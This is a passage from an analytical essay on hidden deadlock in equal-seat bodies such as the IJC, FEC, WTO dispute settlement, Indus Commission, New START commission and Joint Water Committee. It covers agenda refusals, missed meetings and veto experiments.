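These bodies also differ in ways unrelated to who picks the questions. Dividing a catch between rivals is harder than agreeing on how to map a flood plain, and many of the IJC's questions are like the second. The fish commissions should therefore fail more often even if nobody filters the IJC's questions. But a catch limit is a number, so two sides that want 6 and 8 can settle on 7. They will also meet again next January, when the losing side can ask for something in return. The FEC's commissioners have less room to compromise because they must decide whether to open an investigation, though they can narrow its scope.

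The members differ as well. Salmon commissioners serve at the pleasure of the governments that appoint them, and nobody expects them to ignore their instructions. The IJC's commissioners promise to be impartial. FEC commissioners often come from party work. Franz mentions a former chief counsel to the Republican National Committee and a former aide to two Democratic senators. But the FEC rarely tied in the years Franz studied, even though it had partisan members and many complaints filed by outsiders, so neither feature is enough to produce deadlock.

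Failure rates are hard to compare across these bodies because they have no common unit of decision. The IJC hardly ever votes, the FEC may vote several times on one case, and the salmon commission's decisions are most naturally counted by season. At their 2018 meeting, the halibut commissioners failed to set catch limits but approved fishing dates, two annual budgets, several changes to the regulations and a new chairman. The failure rate for that year is low if all of these count as decisions, but 100 percent if only the catch limits, the main purpose of the meeting, are counted.

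The best evidence that the agenda rule matters comes from comparing different kinds of decisions within the FEC, because the same commissioners make them all. Outsiders submit complaints and requests for advisory opinions, but the commissioners have considerable freedom over whether to write new rules. In the year to June 2009, the Congressional Research Service found deadlocks in about 13 percent of cases and 17 percent of advisory opinions, but no recorded deadlocks on rules.

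That covers only one year and few rules, and Congress sometimes orders the FEC to write a rule. The calm did not last, and by 2019 *Roiled in Partisan Deadlock, Federal Election Commission Is Failing*, by Holman and Winchester, listed regulations among the areas in which the agency had largely stopped functioning. The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, noted more than nine years after *Citizens United* that the FEC had never amended its rules to account for super PACs, the independent groups that can raise unlimited money. Super PACs are a good candidate for hidden deadlock because the subject is large and the FEC left it alone for so long.

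A rough calculation shows how much disagreement a referral filter could hide. In Hunter's figures, the commissioners split on every substantive vote in 84 of 839 closed cases. Suppose a case could reach the commissioners only if both parties agreed to refer it, and this rule had kept out 76 of the 84 split cases and no others. The record would then contain 8 split cases in 763, or about 1 percent, which is lower than the IJC's rate. The FEC would have a reputation for consensus even though its commissioners were as divided as before.

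The size of the effect seems to depend on how far apart the two sides are. The halibut commission's failure rate is less than half a percentage point above the IJC's, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Franz's cases had at least one failed vote about 5 percent of the time, about three points above the IJC's rate, and part of that gap comes from counting votes that didn't decide the outcome. These figures give little reason to think that the IJC would tie constantly if Canada and the United States sent it everything. But for sides as divided as the two parties at the FEC after 2008, the agenda rule could make the difference between a recorded deadlock rate of about 10 percent and one near zero.

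## Comparison: when one side may refer alone

Either government may send the IJC a question on its own, but by habit neither does, so the IJC's own record can't show what would happen if one did. Two other systems can show this. In trade disputes, governments removed the accused country's veto in 1995, so we can compare disputes before and after. On the Indus, India and Pakistan have an equal-seat commission that either can bypass. If requiring joint consent hides conflict, removing that requirement should bring in more disputes and harder ones.

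### Trade complaints before and after 1995

The General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT) governed most world trade from 1948 until 1995. A government that thought another had broken the rules could ask for a panel of experts to examine its complaint. The panel's report became binding only when the member governments adopted it, and they made decisions by consensus. Because the accused government was one of them, it could block the panel, argue over its terms of reference, or block the report after losing the case.

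Governments gave up these vetoes in stages. In 1989 they made the creation of panels close to automatic and agreed on standard terms of reference, which every later GATT dispute used. Arguments over terms had been a major source of delay, as they can be at the IJC. But the losing side could still block the report. Raghavan (1993), reporting from Geneva, wrote that governments were bringing more disputes but fewer were being resolved, since the losing government often held up adoption of the report.

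The World Trade Organization (WTO), which replaced the GATT in 1995, reversed the consensus rule. A panel now goes ahead, and its report takes effect, unless every member objects, including the one that complained. The accused government can still block the first request for a panel, but it cannot block a second by itself. The United States blocked Brazil's first request on 24 November 2026, in a challenge to extra American duties of 25 and 12.5 percent.

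The WTO's *GATT disputes* counts 316 complaints from 1948 to 1995. The WTO's *Annual Report 2023* (2023) counts 615 from 1995 to the end of 2022.

| | GATT, 1948–1995 | WTO, 1995–2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Complaints | 316 | 615 |
| Average per year | 6.6 | 22 |
| Can the accused government block a panel? | Yes, until 1989 | Only at the first request |
| Can it block the report? | Yes | No, until appeals broke down in 2019 |

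Complaints more than tripled, as the filtering argument predicts, but the rule change doesn't explain the whole increase. The WTO's rules also cover services and intellectual property, which gave governments more to complain about. Raghavan's report shows that complaints were already rising before 1995, although panels were close to automatic by then, so the loss of a veto may also have contributed to that earlier rise.

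New members account for less of the non-participation in WTO disputes than one might expect. *Are developing countries deterred from using the WTO dispute settlement system* (Abbott, 2014) reports that 80 to 90 members had taken no part in any dispute by 2005, and that five countries had brought the vast majority of the complaints from developing countries.

The rise in complaints also didn't last. Pauwelyn and Zhang (2018), in *Busier than ever*, found that new complaints fell from 50 in 1997 to 17 in 2017. By 2022 there were eight, close to the GATT average, even though complainants still didn't need anyone's consent. The early peak could have come from the new rule releasing a backlog of withheld disputes or from governments testing a new set of agreements, and the annual totals can't distinguish between the two.

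Nobody knows how many complaints governments never brought under the GATT because they expected a block. Blocking became more common in the 1980s, which should have discouraged some complaints, but a complaint could be worth making even without a binding ruling because it put pressure on the other side. The number is also easy to overestimate. Abbott's silent members brought no complaints under the new rules even though they faced no veto, and governments under the old rules could have held back for the same reasons.

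### A veto over the judges

The 1995 reform took away the losing side's veto and gave it in exchange a right of appeal to a standing Appellate Body with seven seats. Filling a seat requires consensus, so any one WTO member can block an appointment. The United States has blocked appointments for years, and since December 2019 the Appellate Body has had too few judges to hear a case. A government that loses before a panel can still appeal, and the panel's report then stays unadopted because no one can hear the appeal, which gives that government something close to the veto the losing side had under the GATT.

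At the November 2026 meeting, Colombia proposed on behalf of 132 members that the WTO start filling the vacancies on its Appellate Body. This was the group's 102nd attempt. According to the WTO's *Brazil requests dispute panel regarding additional duties imposed by the United States* (2026), the United States refused again, arguing that the Appellate Body had invented rights and obligations that members never agreed to, and said it had identified 56 examples from 2000 to 2019.

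This is a serious objection, and it shows why a government might attack the judges when it can no longer keep cases from them. Under the GATT, a government that disliked a ruling could block it. Under the WTO, it had to accept the ruling or disable the court. When the United States disabled the court, it blocked everyone else's appeals too.

Some members have agreed to use arbitration for appeals among themselves, but this restores a final ruling only for the governments that join. Others prefer to keep bargaining. A panel reported in July 2026 on China's complaint about Turkish measures on electric vehicles, and the two countries have asked the other members to delay adopting the report until 17 December while the two look for a settlement.

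Most of the fall in new complaints came before appeals stopped, so the blockade can't be its main cause. It may have contributed to the low figure for 2022, since there is less reason to file a complaint if the loser can leave the ruling unresolved. But the blockade itself is easy to see, since anyone can count the 102 failed proposals.

### One commissioner each

India and Pakistan each appoint one commissioner, normally a senior engineer, to the Permanent Indus Commission, so every disagreement is a tie. The two countries created the Commission in the Indus Waters Treaty of 1960, which the World Bank helped them negotiate. The treaty gives India the three eastern rivers of the Indus system and Pakistan most of the use of the three western ones. India is upstream and may build hydroelectric plants on the western rivers, within design limits. The disputes that have gone beyond the Commission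 are about those plants.

The treaty contains two opposite referral rules, which the Permanent Court of Arbitration's *Award on the Competence of the Court* sets out. If one government alone refers a general problem about developing the rivers, the other country's commissioner needs permission from home before working on it. That is a joint-consent rule. But if the question is what the treaty means, or whether somebody has broken it, the Commission has to examine it, and either side can then take it further:

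1. A disagreement begins as a "question", which the two commissioners try to settle.
2. If they fail, it becomes a "difference". Either commissioner can ask for a neutral expert if, in that commissioner's opinion, the matter is on the treaty's list of technical subjects. The expert's decision is binding.
3. If the matter is not on the list, or the expert thinks it belongs elsewhere, it becomes a "dispute". Either government can call for negotiations. If they look unlikely to succeed, or the other side stalls for more than a month, either government can demand a court of arbitration, whose chair has a casting vote.

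The drafters expected stalling, so a government that decides the Commission's report on a dispute is taking too long doesn't have to wait for it. The IJC's umpire, by contrast, can't act without both governments' consent.

This arrangement also gives the complaining side a reason to put a deadlock on the record, because it can't take its complaint further until the commissioners have failed to agree. At the IJC, usually nobody gains anything from a formal split.

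For 45 years, neither India nor Pakistan took a dispute outside the Commission. Pakistan first did so in 2005, over the Baglihar plant on the Chenab River, and an expert ruled in 2007. The Commission had met 118 times by May 2022 and had settled many questions itself. The lack of referrals before 2005 could mean that the threat of outside judges made the commissioners reasonable, or that India had built little that Pakistan wanted to challenge.

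#### Kishenganga: India objects but takes part

India told Pakistan in 1994 that it planned to build a plant on the Kishenganga, a tributary of the Jhelum. By 2008 Pakistan had six objections, and two meetings of the Commission failed to resolve them. Pakistan's commissioner then provisionally dropped one, proposed appointing an expert for three and treated the other two as disputes for a court. In August 2009 India replied that appointing an expert or negotiators was "not warranted at present".

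Under a joint-consent rule, the matter would probably have stopped there. Instead, Pakistan requested a court of arbitration in May 2010, and India took part. India argued, among other things, that an expert should have examined the case first. The judges unanimously rejected this argument, partly because India had always maintained in the Commission that no difference existed, and so couldn't claim that there was one for an expert to settle. A government that can't veto a referral can still try to deny that a disagreement exists, but this ruling made that tactic riskier.

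The judges ruled partly for each side. India could divert the river for power, but had to leave at least 9 cubic metres per second flowing downstream, or the whole flow when the river carried less. It could not clear sediment by draining the reservoir below a set level, except in an unforeseen emergency. The case took about three years.

#### Ratle: two requests at once

Several objections to Kishenganga remained, and Pakistan had similar ones to Ratle, a larger plant on the Chenab. The commissioners settled only one, in 2014, when Pakistan accepted India's technical case for the height of the Kishenganga dam above its highest water level. At their meeting in early 2015, Pakistan's commissioner said a difference had arisen over how much water Ratle could store, and India's denied it.

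In 2016 Pakistan asked the World Bank, which makes some of the appointments, to help set up a court to consider two plants. India asked it for a neutral expert on the same plants. The treaty had no rule on which request should come first. According to the World Bank (2018), it paused both processes that December and spent five years unsuccessfully seeking a compromise. It resumed the appointments in March 2022.

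Meanwhile India had finished Kishenganga and opened it in 2018. Pakistan's commissioner had warned of such a "fait accompli" in 2015. A right to refer alone is worth much less if someone else must appoint the judges and can be caught between two governments.

India has never accepted the second court. The Jamaica Gleaner article *Indus Waters Treaty* (2026) gives a strict reading of the treaty, in which a dispute exists only if the matter falls outside the expert's list or the expert says so. On that reading, Pakistan skipped a step. The court unanimously rejected India's objections in July 2023. It has five judges instead of the usual seven because India did not appoint its two. India did sign the neutral expert's terms of appointment that year, so at that stage it objected to the court but was still willing to have an outsider decide.

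#### Abeyance

In April 2025 gunmen killed 26 people, mostly tourists, in Indian-administered Kashmir. India blamed Pakistan and announced that it was holding the treaty "in abeyance" until Pakistan ended its support for cross-border terrorism. Pakistan denied involvement in the attack.

The court continued the case without India. In August 2025 it ruled that India must generally let the western rivers flow and that exceptions for power plants are narrow. India ignored an invitation to a hearing in April 2026 on whether the treaty was still in force. In May 2026 the court added rules on how much water a plant may hold back, as the Permanent Court of Arbitration's *The Court of Arbitration Renders Award Concerning Maximum Pondage* (2026) explains.

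On 31 August the judges ruled unanimously that it was. They also barred India from pouring concrete at Ratle above specified levels until 90 days after the neutral expert rules on the design. *Hague arbitration panel says India must honor water-sharing treaty with Pakistan* (Ahmed and Saaliq, 2026) reports that the expert is expected to decide in July 2027. The ban gives Pakistan protection while the case is pending, which it lacked at Kishenganga during the World Bank's pause.

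The ruling protects Pakistan only if India obeys it. India's foreign ministry rejected the "so-called award" within hours, and Business Standard's *The river in between* (2026) described India's terms as unchanged in October. Krishnan (2026), in *India rejects Hague ruling on Indus waters*, quotes the Pakistani analyst Ayesha Siddiqa, who thinks the ruling may be impossible to implement but gives Pakistan "a moral edge". India would need years or decades to build the dams and canals required to turn off the rivers.

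The more immediate loss is the Commission, which has not met since May 2022, according to *Pakistan Wins Indus Waters Battle at The Hague* (Hussain, 2026). Pakistan says India has also blocked site inspections since 2023 and stopped sharing routine river-flow data.

The timing gives some support to the view that Pakistan's use of its right drove India out. The Commission last met two months after the World Bank restarted the two cases, and nearly three years before the attack in Kashmir. India still calls the court "illegally constituted". But Pakistan had also started the Kishenganga case alone, and India stayed to argue it. India's stated reasons for abeyance mostly concern terrorism, population, energy and climate. Pakistan's second case probably made the Commission harder to keep going, but the attack and the wider hostility better explain why India suspended the whole treaty.

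### Two American cases at the World Court

At the International Court of Justice, the UN's court for disputes between states, two states can submit a case together by special agreement, or one can bring it alone if the other has accepted the court's jurisdiction in advance.

In 1984 the United States was party to two cases before the court, one referred by both sides and one by the other side alone. Canada and the United States had asked the court to draw their maritime boundary in the Gulf of Maine, and both accepted the line it drew that October. Nicaragua had sued over American support for rebels and the mining of its harbours. After the court decided in November that it could hear the case, the United States stopped taking part. It withdrew its general acceptance of the court's jurisdiction in 1985 and did not comply with the judgment against it in 1986.

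But the cases differed in much more than who brought them, since a fishing boundary is easier to give up than a war. A state sued against its will also sometimes complies. Cameroon, for example, brought a case alone against Nigeria in 1994 over the oil-rich Bakassi peninsula and won in 2002. Nigeria at first rejected the result, then withdrew its troops in 2006 and completed the handover in 2008.

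Comparing compliance rates raises the same selection problem as comparing ties. Suppose that states obey 90 percent of rulings in mild disputes and 50 percent in severe ones, whether the case was referred jointly or by one side. A court gets 20 joint cases, 18 of them mild, and 20 unilateral cases, 8 of them mild.

| | Mild | Severe | Rulings obeyed | Compliance rate | Severe disputes resolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
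| Joint | 18 | 2 | 17.2 | 86% | 1 |
| Unilateral | 8 | 12 | 13.2 | 66% | 6 |

Joint submission has a compliance rate 20 points higher, though in this example consent has no effect on whether anyone complies. The unilateral cases resolve six times as many severe disputes. Compliance rates, like tie rates, can therefore make the less useful procedure look better.

### Conflict in the open

Unilateral referral is good at revealing conflict. Without it, Pakistan's objections to Kishenganga would have ended with India's reply in 2009, and historians might have found only a polite note that the time was not right. Unilateral referral is less reliable at resolving conflict, because the losing side still has to cooperate. India argued its case in 2010 but stayed away after 2022 under the same treaty and right of referral, so the rule alone doesn't determine whether a government will take part.

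The losing side can also withhold cooperation without leaving altogether. The United States is still a member of the WTO but has blocked appointments, and India has not formally ended the treaty but has stayed away from hearings and meetings. Each refused cooperation that the other side still needed. This helps anyone looking for hidden deadlock, because a government's absence from a scheduled hearing is much easier to document than a reference that nobody made.

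Referring a dispute alone can leave the people who depend on the river worse off. Pakistan has several favourable rulings but says it gets no flow data or inspections. Canada faced a similar choice on a smaller scale over Devils Lake, where referring alone would have produced only advice. The case for referring alone is stronger where a ruling binds the other side, or at least where construction has to stop while the judges decide.

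## Records from adversaries: agenda refusals, missed meetings and drafts never tabled

Canada and the United States are close allies. Governments that distrust each other may find it harder to keep an equal-seat body running, because a disagreement can prevent the members from meeting, and then they hold no vote that could end in a tie.

Rival governments usually want to blame each other publicly, so a refusal that Canada would politely call "premature" may come with a press release. These accounts are self-serving, but they give researchers at least two versions to compare.

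### New START: a session that Russia called off

The New START treaty limited the long-range nuclear weapons of the United States and Russia from 2011 until it expired in February 2026. Its Bilateral Consultative Commission dealt with problems in carrying it out. Each country sent a delegation that spoke for its government, and neither could outvote the other. A disagreement between the two governments was therefore also a disagreement within the commission, which isn't always so at the IJC.

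The commission could change the treaty's Protocol, which sets out the detailed procedures, but only in ways that left both sides' substantive rights and obligations alone, according to the Bureau of Verification, Compliance, and Implementation's *Bilateral Consultative Commission (BCC)* (2010), a US fact sheet. That left plenty of technical business to agree on. In the Bilateral Consultative Commission's *Decision on the Number of Launches of ICBMs and SLBMs* (2012), for example, the two sides settled how many of their 2011 missile launches they would exchange flight data on. Under an agreement of the same date, in a collection from the U.S. Department of Defense (2012), any "ambiguities and unresolved questions" about demonstrations of that data go back to the commission. These papers record a series of agreements but don't show how many of the unresolved questions stayed unresolved.

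The treaty required at least two sessions a year unless both sides agreed otherwise, but the two governments still had to negotiate the dates. In July 2017, Defense Daily reported, senior diplomats from the two countries committed to future sessions and promised to exchange scheduling proposals. Even with a session scheduled, neither delegation could make the other discuss a topic it wanted to raise.

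Russia and the United States suspended inspections of each other's bases in March 2020 because of the pandemic, and in August 2022 Russia barred American inspectors from its sites. The commission was due to meet in Cairo from 29 November to 6 December 2022, but Russia called off the session the day before it was to start. Russian officials said that the Americans wanted to talk only about restarting inspections and had ignored Russia's priorities, and that the war in Ukraine had also affected the decision. Russia had long complained that it couldn't confirm that the United States had permanently converted some of its bombers and submarine launchers to non-nuclear use. The State Department said that Russia had postponed the meeting unilaterally and that the United States was ready to reschedule it as soon as possible.

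Suppose that discussing inspections is worth 3 to the United States and −1 to Russia, while discussing the converted weapons is worth 3 to Russia and −1 to the United States. A session on both subjects is worth 2 to each side, so both attend. A session on inspections alone is worth −1 to Russia, so Russia doesn't attend. By Russia's account, the Americans were offering only inspections. But if Russia was using its absence to put pressure on Washington over Ukraine, it would have refused any agenda. President Putin suspended Russia's participation in the treaty three months later, in a speech largely about the war, which gives some support to this explanation.

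In January 2023 the State Department reported to Congress that Russia was not complying with the treaty because it was refusing inspections and had failed to hold a session of the commission on the treaty's timetable. The second ground is unusual. The United States could officially report a missed meeting as a violation because the treaty required meetings. Canada and the United States break no timetable when they decline to refer a river dispute to the IJC, so no comparable finding follows.

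### The maritime talks: who agreed to what agenda

Since 1998 the American and Chinese militaries have met under the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement to discuss how to keep their ships and aircraft from colliding. Some people now suggest these talks as a model for a US–China dialogue on AI. The two delegations consult without voting and settle the agenda beforehand, so either side can hold up a meeting by not agreeing to the topics.

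In 2020 the U.S. and Chinese militaries agreed to hold their annual meeting by video from 14 to 16 December. The Chinese delegation never joined. On the last day, U.S. Indo-Pacific Command issued a press release, *PLA a ‘No-Show’ for Operational Maritime and Aviation Safety Dialogue* (2020), in which its commander, Admiral Phil Davidson, called the absence "another example that China does not honor its agreements". The Diplomat's *PLA No-Shows US-China Maritime Safety Talks* (2020) reported that the Chinese had apparently neither cancelled nor given notice.

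The Chinese navy's spokesman, Liu Wensheng, blamed the Americans entirely. In China Daily (2020), he said that China had sent suggestions on the topics and arrangements on 18 November and that the United States had insisted on its own "unilateral agenda". According to the South China Morning Post, he complained that the Americans had tried to go ahead before the two sides agreed on an agenda.

These accounts are more compatible than they sound. Both sides say they had agreed to meet by video that year, and neither says they had settled their differences over the agenda. China could have sent its proposals in November, received an answer it disliked, and stayed away in December without telling anyone.

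It is less clear what the Chinese wanted to discuss, but American statements suggest that they may have proposed something broader. The American press release describes the talks' purpose as reviewing unsafe incidents, assessing rules of behaviour and discussing ways to operate more safely. In it, the Americans promised to address Chinese concerns "in the appropriate forum", and Davidson asked China to treat the meeting as "an operational safety dialogue".

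The next meeting fits this guess. The South China Morning Post reported that when the talks resumed on 15–17 December 2021, China urged the United States to stop sending ships and aircraft to the South China Sea, calling this the source of the risk. China wanted to discuss whether the Americans should be there at all. Accepting the US agenda, on how the two militaries should behave when they meet at sea, would have gone some way towards accepting the American presence, so the choice of topics was part of the dispute.

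China wasn't refusing all military contact in 2020. Pacific Forum (2021) notes that the two militaries had recently launched a dialogue on crisis communications. This makes it more likely that the obstacle was the maritime agenda, or at least something specific to that meeting.

The next interruption had a different cause, and this time the reason was public. In August 2022 China cancelled the maritime meetings, along with other military talks, and announced this as a countermeasure to a visit to Taiwan by Nancy Pelosi, the Speaker of the US House of Representatives. The talks resumed in April 2024, about twenty months later.

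Both interruptions stopped joint work without producing a tie, so both count as hidden deadlock in the broad sense. The 2020 absence suggests that the two sides disagreed over something the talks might have covered. The 2022 cancellation shows only that one side was willing to give up the talks to punish the other; the delegates might have agreed on every safety question before them. Estimates of how often the two sides would deadlock should therefore exclude punitive cancellations, though these are probably the greater concern when judging whether the talks will be available in a crisis.

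### The Joint Water Committee: how to refuse without refusing

Israel and the Palestinians created 26 joint committees under their interim agreement of 1995. By 2009 only two survived, one of them the Joint Water Committee. It was supposed to operate for a five-year interim period but continued because the two sides never reached a final settlement.

*Parched*, a report by Hareuveni (2023) for the Israeli human rights group B'Tselem, states that each side has the same number of members and that they must decide unanimously. Every new water or sewage project in the West Bank needs the consent of both sides, though Al-Monitor (2017) lists the Jordan River as the exception. The members came to apply this rule to quite small works. *A Breakthrough at Long Last?*, by Frings and Lutz, reports that any pipe more than five centimetres wide or 200 metres long needed approval.

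This resembles a forced agenda because a town that wants a well has to apply. The committee's records, along with Frings and Lutz's figures for the Israeli side, show what happened to the applications up to 2008.

| | Palestinian projects | Israeli applications |
|---|---|---|
| Submitted | 417 | 135 |
| Approved | 236 | 134 |
| Rejected | 22 | 1 |
| Still pending | 143 | 0 |

The few Palestinian projects missing from the lower rows were withdrawn or ran into obstacles after approval. Frings and Lutz give a higher total of 602 Palestinian applications. They may be counting applications while the committee's records count projects, but the difference is a reason not to treat any of these figures as exact.

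Only 22 of the 417 Palestinian projects, or 5 percent, ended in formal rejection. Among projects that were either approved or rejected, the rejection rate is under 9 percent. If pending projects count as refusals, the rate is about 40 percent.

#### What a pending file can do

For a town short of water, an undecided application has the same effect as a rejected one. A project needs approval from both sides, and if there is no deadline after which silence counts as consent, either side can block it by never answering. The Palestinian Water Authority listed 106 water projects as pending, some since 1999, which would have improved the supply of about 1.1 million people.

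A side that wants to block a project can gain more by leaving it pending than by rejecting it, because it doesn't have to defend a decision and still has something to trade. Frings and Lutz say that Israel made its approval of Palestinian projects depend on Palestinian approval of water supplies for Israeli settlements. The Palestinian members approved almost everything Israel submitted. Counting those approvals could overstate cooperation, because a member may approve a settlement's pipeline to get a well for Hebron without supporting the pipeline itself.

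When the committee makes no decision, the Palestinians lose far more than Israel does. Israel fully controls Area C, which covers about 60 percent of the West Bank. Frings and Lutz report that Israel often built there without waiting for the committee but consistently prevented unauthorized Palestinian construction. Palestinian projects in Area C also needed a permit from the Israeli army's Civil Administration. Of 202 proposed Palestinian wells, the committee approved 65, and the Palestinians completed only 38.

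Some questions could never become applications, because the 1995 agreement limits the committee's remit to the West Bank part of the shared aquifer. Most of Israel's pumping stations are outside that area. Israel therefore has a say over Palestinian wells, but the Palestinians have no say over most Israeli wells, despite their equal seats on the committee. According to Frings and Lutz, Palestinians used 14 percent of the water that the two sides pumped from the aquifer in 2015.

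Some files were pending for reasons other than a veto. Israeli officials said that many Palestinian projects were poorly prepared or went beyond the agreement, and that Israel had licensed far more water than the agreement's first allotment required. The Palestinians answered that much of this water never came out of the ground. Sewage projects stalled partly because Israel required a stricter purity standard than the World Health Organization's, and partly because it often wanted the plants to serve settlements too. A researcher could reasonably count serving settlements as a political condition but hesitate to say the same of the purity standard.

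One episode suggests that the quality of the applications wasn't the only obstacle. A Palestinian representative recalled that the committee was completely deadlocked in about 1998, until American aid officials insisted on attending. The committee then approved eleven wells. The officials' presence is the simpler explanation, although the applications might have improved in the meantime.

#### Seven years with hardly a meeting

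The two sides had agreed at the start to meet every two months. According to one tally, the committee's technical subcommittee met six or more times in only four of the years from 1996 to 2008. It met ten times in 2000, the year the second Palestinian uprising began, but only twice in each year from 2002 to 2004, and once in 2008. These numbers are uncertain because some meetings were informal and left no minutes.

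By 2010 the Palestinian side no longer wanted to approve settlement projects, because each approval could later be taken as recognition of the settlements. Its members first refused to sign the minutes and then withdrew. Frings and Lutz say that the committee still met occasionally in emergencies to discuss projects it had already approved, but Rasgon, Lazaroff and Udasin (2017) report that it last met in 2010. They also report that 97 Palestinian projects were on hold when the boycott ended.

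The Palestinian members walked out even though their side needed the committee more than Israel did. They couldn't end the trade of wells for settlement pipelines by voting against the pipelines, since Israel would then have held up the wells. Leaving also meant going without the wells, which they accepted for years.

On 15 January 2017 the two sides signed a one-page agreement to restart the committee. Mladenov (2017), in *Statement by United Nations Special Coordinator for the Middle East Peace Process*, called it an important step if fully implemented. The committee met that May. Frings and Lutz read the new terms as limiting the committee to Palestinian applications and exempting many pipes and other distribution works from its approval. Projects affecting groundwater, including wells, would still need approval.

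The agreement made the committee easier to run by taking the most divisive subject off its agenda. Israeli settlement projects continued, but the Palestinian members no longer had to approve them. A researcher who compared the committee's records before and after 2017 might find fewer conflicts and conclude that the members had learned to cooperate. The exemption for Palestinian pipes was still a real gain, because a town could now lay a pipe unless someone had grounds to stop it, instead of waiting for consent that might never come.

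### The Security Council's hidden veto

The UN Security Council has fifteen members, and any of the five permanent ones (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) can veto a substantive resolution. Although it isn't an equal-seat commission, it is useful here because outsiders watch it so closely that they have described in some detail what happens to proposals that never reach a vote.

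*Living with the Veto* (2026), by the independent research group Security Council Report, uses the terms "hidden veto" and "pocket veto" for cases in which a permanent member threatens to veto a draft resolution and the sponsors either never put it to a vote or change it substantially first. A resolution that passes unanimously after its sponsors have removed sanctions to avoid a veto would therefore count as a hidden veto, though the voting record would show only votes in favour.

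The public record is poor because it includes a draft only if its sponsors circulate it as an official Council document, which they usually do only when they reasonably expect it to pass. People who were in the room may talk about an open threat, but an implied one is harder to establish because the diplomat who supposedly made it can deny having meant it as a threat.

Security Council Report suggests that a think tank or university could document veto threats through regular contact with Council members. It would record whether a draft existed, what it contained, who threatened to veto it, and how they made the threat, such as in a closed meeting or a private conversation. It would also explain any conflicts between accounts. Diplomats who have reasons to keep quiet would need to trust the researchers, which is probably why nobody has a complete list.

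Even the formal record has small gaps. Security Council Report counts 320 vetoes through 2025, but its totals for the five permanent members add up to 318. The other two were cast in private meetings about choosing a Secretary-General, and the official communiqués did not identify who cast them.

Security Council Report's *The Veto* (2024) notes that sponsors sometimes force a vote they know they will lose, to show support for a cause and to put each member's position on record. Permanent members vetoed 37 drafts from 2015 to 2024, about three times as many a year as in the previous twenty-five years, when they vetoed 30. The seven drafts vetoed in 2024 were the most in any year since 1986.

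The increase shows that withholding is far from universal, but not whether it has become less common. The permanent members may disagree more, which could have increased both open and hidden vetoes. Sponsors may also have become more willing to lose in public. Since 2022 the General Assembly has held a debate after each veto, which gives sponsors another reason to force a vote, but the increase began well before then.

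A fall in vetoes is just as hard to interpret. The permanent members cast eight vetoes in 2024 and four in 2025. The UAE Mission to the UN (2026) welcomed the reduction but was still worried about how they use the veto. The fall could mean that the Council agreed on more, or that several sponsors decided not to table their drafts after a veto threat.

### What a researcher can count

These bodies leave four kinds of evidence that a count of tied votes would miss. The first three would provide some of the data for the measures of referral and delay proposed earlier for the IJC.

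1. Refused agenda items. A researcher needs the list of topics that each side proposed as well as the agenda they adopted. China's suggestions of 18 November 2020 would be a good starting point if either government published them. Some refusals are justified because the item belongs elsewhere, so the researcher also has to compare each item with the body's remit.

2. Postponed and missed sessions. These are easiest to find where a treaty or plan fixes how often the two sides meet. The length of the gap is more informative than the number of cancellations, since China's single announcement in August 2022 stopped the maritime talks for twenty months. The stated reason should go in a separate column, with disputes inside the body's remit kept apart from protests about something else.

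3. Pending files. The difficulty is deciding when a slow answer has become a refusal. A limit of one year would have been badly wrong for the Joint Water Committee. It approved 28 of the 97 Palestinian projects submitted from January 2005, and 17 of those 28 had waited a year or more. None of them waited longer than eighteen months, but eight wells proposed in 1996 had waited twenty-five. A limit of about three years would have avoided counting any of these as refusals, at the price of missing some recent ones.

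4. Drafts that someone circulated but never put to a vote. Successive versions of the same text are valuable too, because they show what the sponsors removed. Without the drafts, a researcher has to rely on interviews, preferably with people from both sides.

A single dispute can leave many of these traces. The Palestinian boycott, for example, could count as about forty missed meetings (one every two months for seven years) or as 97 suspended projects. Researchers should therefore report the number of separate disputes alongside the number of traces, as with the salmon commission's lost seasons.

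How strongly these traces suggest a deadlock also depends on the commission. Russian and American delegates at the New START commission spoke for their governments, so if the governments disagreed about a question, putting it on the agenda would almost certainly have produced a deadlock. A refused agenda item there is close to an unrecorded tie. A refusal is weaker evidence of deadlock at the IJC, because the commissioners might have agreed, as they did on Garrison.

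## Laboratory experiments: vetoes in committees and readers of filtered records

Nobody can go back and refer Devils Lake to the IJC to see whether the commissioners would have tied. Economists can create similar situations in a laboratory, where they decide who may block what and pay participants according to the result. Some experiments study how people bargain when a member of the group has a veto. Others study how people interpret a record with missing cases, as anyone judging an equal-seat commission by its ties must do.

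### Bargaining with a veto in the room

Kagel, Sung and Winter (2010), in *Veto power in committees*, had committees divide a sum of money. Committees with a veto player, who could block any decision but couldn't impose one, took longer to decide and reached less consensus than the others. Members without a veto were much more willing to compromise than the veto player. The veto also substantially increased the proposer's power.

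Sung (2007), in *Dissertation abstract*, describes an urgent version of the experiment, in which the sum shrank by 50 percent each time a proposal failed, and a non-urgent version, in which it shrank by 5 percent. After three failures, a sum of 100 would fall to 12.50 in the urgent version and to about 86 in the non-urgent one.

The veto changed how long the committees took and who gave way, so looking only at the final decisions would miss much of its effect. This is another reason to measure delay as well as ties at a real commission. But the shrinking sum hurt everyone on the committee, as a flood or a lost fishing season does. This is much less true of a disputed dam. A side that loses little from delay, like Israel on the Joint Water Committee, can presumably hold out longer than a veto player whose own share is shrinking.

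In theory, the members without a veto should do even worse and end up with nothing, as Winter (1994) showed in *Voting And Vetoing*. Suppose three people divide 100 by majority vote and one of them has a veto. That person needs only one partner, so the other two have to undercut each other to be included. Winter also studied limiting the veto player's power by setting a deadline for the negotiations or adding members without vetoes.

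An equal-seat commission is different because both sides can block. Neither can play its partners off against each other, and there are no weaker members to make the compromises. If veto players compromise less than other people, two of them may well deadlock. But they could also settle more readily, because neither has a weaker partner to exploit.

In the *Dissertation abstract*, Sung recommends limiting veto players' right to propose or to chair, because combining either role with a veto gives them too much power. Both chairs at the IJC come from a side that can block, so following this advice there would mean giving an outsider some control over the agenda.

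An agreement can also become the starting point for the next negotiation, as last year's catch limits do at the halibut commission. Nunnari (2021), in *Dynamic Legislative Bargaining with Veto Power*, models a committee that repeatedly divides a dollar, with each division in force until the members agree on a new one. In the model, a single veto player eventually gets nearly everything, whatever the first division was, though more slowly if that player has less power to set the agenda. If each side had a veto and the sum were fixed, no change could leave both better off, so the first division would last.

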